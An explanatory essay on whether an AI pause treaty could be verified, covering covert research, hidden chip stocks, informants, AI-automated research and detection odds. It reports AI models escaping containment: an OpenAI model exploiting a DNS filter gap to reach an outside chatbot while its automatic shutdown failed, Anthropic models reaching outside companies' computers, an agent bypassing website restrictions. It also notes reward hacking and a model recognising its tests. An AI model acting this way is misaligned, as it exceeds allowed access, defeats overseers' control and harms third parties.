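Satellites, power records and chip registers help inspectors find hardware. A government could also cheat in ways that need little or no extra hardware, such as researching better training methods, copying a model, or running forbidden work on computers it had declared. Inspectors would mostly have to detect such cheating through the people doing the work, and AI is beginning to replace some of them.

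Some people who want the option of a pause also think AI is unusually hard to police. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark call detection "much more challenging than with other technologies." They argue that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that the inputs to training have many ordinary uses. They add that anyone who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. But missile silos are among the easiest weapons sites to find, so a small laboratory would be a fairer comparison.

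### Copies, deleted files and shared computers

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Nuclear-style accounting, which looks for missing material, would not reveal a copy because the original is still there. A training method is even easier to move, because a researcher can memorize it.

Software also leaves nothing like the uranium dust that inspectors can find years later. Researchers keep notes, code and records of their experiments, and an inspector with a search warrant might find them, but a government with a few hours' warning could destroy the drives that hold them.

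Declared data centers are a different problem, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests software that would classify the work from its power use and memory traffic. This might distinguish training a model from running one, but it would have more trouble telling a permitted experiment from a forbidden one. Inspectors could also screen users' requests to a model for signs of banned research. Because running a model takes few chips, this would give high confidence only if inspectors covered nearly every cluster. Users could also disguise their requests.

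A covert team that found a useful new method would want a large cluster to train a model with it, and most large clusters would be under inspection. Inspectors who reviewed the training code there could notice the undeclared method. A government could therefore hide a discovery much more easily than use it at scale, unless it also had a large secret data center.

### How few chips research needs

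MIRI has argued that chip limits alone would not stop research, because about two thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. The evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

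Some of the most important ideas took very little computing. The 2017 experiments behind the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, one H100 could do the same computing in 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP, mostly because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could test them without a full training run. Several of these still needed many chips at once. One method of dividing a model among chips used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

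Barnett concludes that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. MIRI read the two-thirds figure for 16 H100s off one of his graphs, and it is probably too high. He found hardware speeds for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 15 or 16 of those fit within 16 H100s. Ten of the other 13 used more than 10²² FLOP, so their developers probably had clusters larger than 16 H100s. If all ten did and the remaining three didn't, about half of the 36 innovations would fit within 16 H100s.

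The two-thirds figure is better supported for total computation. By Barnett's estimates, 24 of the 36 innovations used less than 10²² FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would require a report.

The study has biases in both directions. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing on larger models. He also left out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and all innovations in the later stages of training. But the researchers whose experiments he counted had no treaty to evade and often had plenty of chips. With fewer chips, they could have run smaller experiments or waited longer for results.

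Research has also come to require more computing. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the total used grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than 10²² FLOP. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the typical innovation in 2028 to use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A hidden research program might therefore use a cluster of that size rather than 16 chips, but satellites would probably miss both.

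*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that some improvements in algorithms do not depend on more computing power, so even strict hardware controls would not stop progress. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites evidence that several of the most valuable innovations help more at large scale than at small. A team with 16 chips could list promising methods without knowing which would improve a frontier model.

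### The people who could expose a program

Perhaps only a few hundred of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies are critical to frontier research. A MIRI researcher guesses that if the top 500 stopped work, frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of their present rate. If so, inspectors could learn a lot by tracking those 500 people. But a government with years to prepare could train replacements, and Scher and colleagues think as many as tens of thousands of people may have the relevant skills.

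Scher and Thiergart judge that governments could set up whistleblower programs and interviews within a year. A whistleblower would need a way to report that the state could not monitor, and probably asylum for close relatives too. A cash reward might also help. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government would pay no penalty for a secret program until someone had exposed it and forced the government to pay, so other treaty members would have to fund the reward. Besides researchers, Wasil and colleagues mention contractors and local residents, who might notice deliveries or guards at an undeclared site.

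Inspectors could interview researchers in a neutral country and compare their accounts of their work. Some would lie, and lie detectors are too unreliable to identify them. China's travel limits would also make it harder to hold interviews abroad, or for a witness to accept asylum, unless Beijing agreed to exceptions.

Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, recruit agents inside a project, or pose as recruiters for a fake one. Fake offers might deter researchers from accepting real ones, since a researcher could not be sure who was making an offer.

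A sudden drop in publications can also reveal secret work, as it did to the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov in 1942. The International Atomic Energy Agency still collects scientific papers for clues about nuclear programs. This method would work less well for AI, because the leading labs already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. The MIRI draft would weaken it further by banning publication of some research. Everyone in those fields would then stop publishing, including researchers who had complied with the treaty and ended their work. Inspectors would learn more by asking what those researchers were now working on.

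Historical programs suggest very different chances of exposure. The wartime Los Alamos laboratory had perhaps 2,000 staff on average for a little over two years, and at least three Soviet spies. Three spies would be roughly one per 1,500 person-years. The Soviet biological weapons program had at least 25,000 staff at its height and continued for 14 years after the ban on such weapons before a senior defector revealed its scale. That is one such defection in up to 350,000 person-years.

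A covert AI project with 500 people would have about a 28 percent chance of at least one informant in its first year at the Los Alamos rate, and about a 0.1 percent chance at the Soviet rate. An American project would probably be closer to 28 percent, because American labs hire from all over the world and their staff often change jobs. A Chinese project would probably fall in between. An informant in either country might tell only a foreign intelligence service, so the public might not find out about the project.

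A treaty would also reduce the number of willing researchers by making the work illegal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The threat of prison would mostly affect researchers at companies and universities, because those working on their own government's orders would have less to fear from the law at home.

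### When AI does the research

MIRI's argument about watching a few hundred experts assumed that people still did most of the research. Anthropic's figures from 2026 show how quickly this is changing. In May, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase. By August, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1 percent early in the year, though none of the measured work was fully autonomous. According to the Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, published by KSL, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

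*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26 percent figure. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. AI was said to "lead" a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. The 26 percent is a rough figure because Anthropic's own model graded its own contribution.

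In October 2026, an outside assessment by the evaluation group METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal information, also found a large effect. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Treaty inspectors would face the same conflict between sharing evidence and protecting secrets, but between rival governments.

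People still contributed most by choosing what to work on. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models for a better next step. The best model, in April 2026, suggested a better step than the researcher's 64 percent of the time. In a separate set of cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. A covert project would therefore still need some experts, but fewer than before.

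In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent thought AI multiplied their output by four, an estimate the company considers somewhat high. With that multiplier, 125 people could do the work of 500. At the Los Alamos rate, the chance of an informant in the first year would then fall from 28 to 8 percent. Anthropic also describes a future in which 100 people could do the work of 10,000. At that ratio, five people could do the work of 500, and the chance would be about 0.3 percent. Inspectors would find it almost impossible to identify five trusted people through interviews unless they already knew whom to ask.

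But the agents that replaced them would need chips. DeepSeek has reported that one of its chips, similar to an H100, can produce nearly 2,000 tokens a second when it serves many users at once. If 30,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would need about 800 such chips. A larger model could need several times as many, and the agents' experiments would need more. These numbers are far above the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit, but a site with one or two thousand chips would look like an ordinary commercial building.

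Smaller projects can already fit under the limit. In a study published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97 percent of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. If all of that money had gone on H100s at $3 an hour each, 16 of them could have done the work in about 16 days.

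People had chosen the problem and how to score the answers. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which supports the view that a small hidden team would struggle to tell which of its discoveries were useful.

Automation could also help inspectors at declared labs. A company can record everything its AI agents do, though it could not reasonably ask the same of its staff. Anthropic screens each action before an agent takes it, and in August it blocked about one action in 47,000. Its monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 most urgent to people. Treaty inspectors could use a similar system to look for banned research. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access to its internal systems, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier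 labs*.

None of these systems would cover a secret site. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could train models to refuse to help break treaties, but a government that had the weights could probably remove that refusal with more training. It might also steal a capable model from a company, since few companies could keep out a determined state. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore ranks secret data centers as the hardest problem. Most forbidden research now needs both experts and computing power, but once AI can do the experts' work, the research will need only computing power.

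### AI compared with nuclear and chemical weapons

The AI column describes the situation in December 2026.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI | Is AI harder to expose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can weigh | Precursors that many ordinary factories use | Chips from a few factories; weights and methods that anyone can copy | No for new chips, yes for software |
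| Facilities | Reactors and enrichment plants | Plants that look like other chemical plants | Very large data centers, or a few hundred chips in an ordinary building | No for the largest sites, yes for small ones |
| Dual use | Enrichment also makes reactor fuel | Most equipment and ingredients have civilian uses | The same chips, and often the same models, serve both purposes | Yes |
| People | Usually thousands, including plant workers | Fewer, with skills common in industry | Hundreds of critical researchers, and probably fewer each year | Yes, increasingly |
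| Proof after the fact | Uranium particles can last for years | Some traces last for years | Owners can erase files within hours, though the chips remain | Yes |
| Existing inspection | The IAEA inspects sites in most countries | The OPCW inspects about 240 industrial sites a year | None under a treaty | Yes, until states build a system |

The largest training runs and the manufacture of advanced chips are no harder to expose than secret weapons programs. To hide such a run, a government would have to conceal tens of thousands of chips and the power to run them, which is at least as difficult as hiding an enrichment plant. But a site that trains a model on a few thousand chips may be no easier to find than a secret chemical plant, and its operators could erase the evidence sooner.

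The claim holds for research on algorithms, copying weights and running an existing model. This work is closer to biological weapons research than to either program in the table, because it too can be done in small laboratories with ordinary civilian uses. The claim probably also holds for forbidden work inside a declared military data center, at least until engineers have built monitoring equipment that both sides trust.

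How hard a covert program is to hide also depends on how far AI has progressed. Until about 2025, people did nearly all the research, and frontier training required very large clusters, so a complete covert program would have been about as hard to hide as a nuclear one. In late 2026, a government could probably hide the research but would have much more trouble hiding the training run that used it. If AI learns to choose its own research directions well, inspectors will lose most of their human sources and have to rely mainly on finding chips.

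Inspectors might have fewer chips to find. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Sixteen H100s would need two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. After one more year of progress, they could produce an equally capable model in about eight months at the slower rate, or 12 days at the faster one. The MIRI draft's research limits are meant to prevent this, but they are the part of the treaty that inspectors would find hardest to check. If covert research continued at near the faster rate, the 16-chip limit could become useless before inspectors found the people responsible.

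## How far a hidden project could get, and whether it would be more dangerous than an open race

If inspectors find a covert program after it has finished training its model, they may be too late, because the staff can copy the weights within hours. How much warning other governments get depends largely on how many chips the program has.

### A training run on hidden chips

A MIRI researcher guesses, in the organization's reply on cheating, that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Governments might hide some chips before signing, and someone might buy gaming chips in bulk and modify them. The guess covers all the chips inspectors would miss, so a single government would probably control only some of them.

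Suppose a program wants to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed at standard precision. With 10,000 chips, the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

With 500,000 chips, the run takes about 6 days. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 chips need 13 megawatts and 500,000 need 650. The MIRI draft assumes faster, less precise arithmetic, which would cut both times by 60 percent. But the example assumes that all the chips work together without breakdowns. If spreading 10,000 chips over several buildings made the run 30 percent slower, it would take about a year.

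A run of this size can produce a very good model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese account of the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, because better algorithms now matter more than larger runs. California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold in their AI safety laws. A treaty with the same threshold would allow most of the 2026 Claude models, although the MIRI draft's limit is 100 times lower.

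Kaplan's figure does not necessarily cover Anthropic's strongest models. In a forum thread, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the Fable and Mythos models to have used more. Nesov's calculations suppose 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5 and perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the larger model whose training Anthropic has delayed until January. Anthropic has not published either number, but they show how much the time depends on the program's goal:

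| Training run | 10,000 chips (13 megawatts) | 100,000 chips (130 megawatts) | 500,000 chips (650 megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 6 days |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.4 years | 87 days | 17 days |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 12 years | 14 months | 87 days |

With today's methods, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would mostly reproduce models that already exist, and a government could get those sooner by copying their weights. Unless the program found better methods, it would need a larger run to gain a lead, so the bottom row is a better guide to how long that would take.

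### What the example leaves out

The table counts only the final run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also use it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. If, as an illustration, a program used four times as much compute on this other work as on a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP, all of the work together would take about four years with 10,000 chips and a month with 500,000.

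The program would also need people who had trained frontier models before, and inspectors would be watching many of them. Inexperienced staff could waste most of a year on a single failed training run with the program's smaller stock of chips. Data would probably be less of a problem, since a government could copy what a lab had already collected.

Better algorithms would shorten the program's training run. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that they account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress. If they cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the 290-day run would take 96 days after one year and 32 after two. A halt would slow algorithmic progress, because most researchers would stop. At a third of the usual pace, which is MIRI's guess for a world without the top 500 researchers, the run would take about 200 days after one year and 140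 after two.

The hidden stock would also shrink as chips failed and inspectors found more of them. MIRI knows of no good estimate of how fast chips fail, but even this slower progress would more than make up for a loss of 10 percent a year. Another commenter in the forum thread concluded that a pause could not last as long as planners had assumed.

A covert program that began today could also use AI to do research. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. But Anthropic has a great many chips, and a program with only 10,000 would have to divide them between the AIs doing the research, their experiments and the next model.

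### Whether exposure would come in time

Past arms violations took a median of about eight years to lead to an accusation. All but the longest run in the table would finish in that time. The quickest accusation, against Syria over its chemical weapons, took about a year. But most of those violations happened where inspectors had no right to look, so an AI treaty with working inspections should lead to accusations sooner.

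The earlier guess was that satellites and power data would have a 35 percent chance of exposing a site with 10,000 chips within a year. If the detection rate is constant, the chance of finding the site during a 290-day run is about 29 percent. Informants and chip records would raise that chance. In the simple model of cheating, 29 percent is already enough to deter a government that trusts its rival to comply, but not one that thinks its rival is cheating.

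For 100,000 chips, the guess was an 80 percent chance per year of finding the site. The run would last only 29 days, so the chance of finding it during the run is about 12 percent. A larger stock of chips shortens the run but does little to hide the program, because the government would first have to build the site and install the chips without anyone noticing. If that took a year, outsiders would probably find the site before the run began.

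The six-day run is best treated as an extreme case. A government that spread 500,000 chips across buildings holding 5,000 each would have to hide 100 buildings and keep their staff quiet.

Exposing the program late would still have some value. The program could hide copies of its model's weights, but it would need a lot of chips to run many instances of the model at once or to train a successor, and other governments could disable those chips.

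### Why a hidden project might be more dangerous

To make a full case against a treaty, critics also have to show that hidden work would be worse than the open race it replaced. Two events from the autumn of 2026 support the critics, because outsiders learned things that a secret program might never have disclosed.

In August, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) that rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had previously rated this risk "very low," according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document. The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse.

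METR then reviewed the argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They were much less impressed by Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

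A covert program could employ its own critics, but only their superiors would hear the objections. In this case the reviewers were outsiders whose conclusions anyone could read.

The review was still a limited check, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and the company could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. Since October, six METR staff have had almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can still remove confidential details. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed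 Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The other event happened at OpenAI on 20 September. A research model in a restricted training environment was trying to answer a question without internet access. It found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

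According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools, its second halt in three months. It abandoned the run in question and resumed frontier training on 1 October. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later in October, OpenAI says it has strengthened its containment and used its strongest models to attack it.

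OpenAI's own systems and staff caught this escape, so a secret program with equally good monitoring could have caught it too, but the public would have missed the warning. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the recent incidents, together with faster AI progress, led some researchers and industry leaders to favor slowing down soon. Voters and foreign governments would have less reason to support an AI treaty if they didn't know about such accidents.

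Secrecy would also stop a program from warning its victims. During safety tests in the summer, Anthropic's models got out of misconfigured test environments and reached outside companies' computers. 北京商报 reports that two of the companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. If a covert program's model broke into a foreign hospital, the government could not warn the hospital without risking exposure.

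Rivals would probably assume the worst about a program they could not see. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently published records of how well their models predict text, which give companies and governments some idea of how fast their rivals are moving. A rival that could not tell whether a hidden program had 10,000 chips or 500,000 might prepare for a training run of six days when the real one would take 290. It might then attack a site, or start its own program, over a threat that was years away.

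A shortage of chips could lead a covert program to train its models in a more dangerous way. Kaplan argues that if labs had to limit the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, they would rely more on reinforcement learning. A badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat, and more training makes the cheating worse. Anthropic gave an automated misalignment test to four models that had gone through later training together. The smallest scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. A covert program that lacked the chips to train a large new model would be tempted to copy an existing one and train it hard on hacking or research tasks, which would be a relatively dangerous way to get a stronger model if Kaplan is right.

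### Why it might be less dangerous

A hidden project would be much smaller than the race it replaced. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If they had a quarter of the world's 20 million frontier chips, their 5 million would be 10 times the highest guess for the hidden stock and 500 times the lowest. The hidden project would also have fewer researchers and could not openly recruit more, so it would probably progress more slowly. That would leave more time to find it, or for safety research to catch up.

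An open race also encourages labs to rush, because a rival may release a better model within weeks. A government that believed it was the only one cheating could spend longer on testing, although fear of discovery or of another hidden program would put it under pressure too.

The project's security might be better as well. It would probably keep its computers off the internet, which would have blocked the route OpenAI's model used in September. It would also have fewer employees who could steal the weights, and perhaps military guards. But Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and anyone who stole a secret program's weights would get a model that no outsider had prepared for.

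Outsiders also see only part of the open race. In June, one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on a Medicare statistics website, but OpenAI didn't tell the Australian authorities until September. 机器之心 describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November, which outsiders learned about in December. The latest scores 186.3 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so even an outside evaluator with full access could miss the danger. Moving the work into secret projects would remove checks that are useful but still weak.

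### How much worse it would have to be

Hidden work could be more dangerous than open work, but a treaty could still reduce the total danger because far less work would happen. We can use the earlier guesses to compare the two.

Under a comprehensive agreement, the highest estimates of the chance of secret frontier training were 5 percent for an American private lab, 5 percent for an American weapons laboratory and 8 percent for China. If these are independent, the chance of at least one such program is about 17 percent. If we round this up to 20 percent, a covert program would have to be five times as dangerous as the open race before the treaty did more harm than good. If the race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, as Roussel and colleagues assume, the covert program would need to carry a 75 percent risk. The loss of outside evaluators or public warnings is no reason to expect a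 difference that large.

Under a civilian-only agreement, by contrast, the estimated chance of secret training was 65 percent for an American lab and 80 percent for China, or about 93 percent for at least one of them. Hidden work would have to be only about 8 percent more dangerous than the open race to cancel the agreement's benefit. That seems quite likely if both armed forces continue at full speed, because the agreement would remove public checks without slowing the race much.

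These calculations leave out the chance that a treaty collapses. If it failed after five years, the open race would resume, and a government that had cheated might start with a lead. They also assume that a covert program would get as far as the open race would have, which exaggerates the program's danger if it has only 10,000 chips.

### A supervised project to estimate the danger

Governments could judge these questions better if they knew what a hidden program might achieve. Some of MIRI's readers suggested a supervised "shadow" project to find this out. The MIRI researcher who discusses the idea is undecided about it.

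The researcher's main doubt is that if international supervision could make this work safe, governments would not need a halt and could let development continue under common safety rules. The researcher thinks even that would carry too high a risk of losing control, though a lower one than today's race. But after a decade or two without frontier research, officials would know less and less about what a covert program could do, which also seems dangerous. The researcher would leave the decision to the treaty's negotiators.

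Choosing the shadow project's size would be difficult. If the authorities gave it 10,000 chips and a cheater had 100,000, its results would be falsely reassuring. If they gave it 500,000, it might become the most advanced AI program in the world.

A safer version of the shadow project would train only small models and use the results to predict what a larger run could do. Kaplan says developers can already forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training from how well it predicts text. But these forecasts miss the gains from reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet from 2024 and early 2025 predicted text equally well, yet their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. A shadow project that avoided reinforcement learning could therefore badly underestimate what a cheater could build with it. Including reinforcement learning would bring the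 project more of the risk the halt was meant to prevent.
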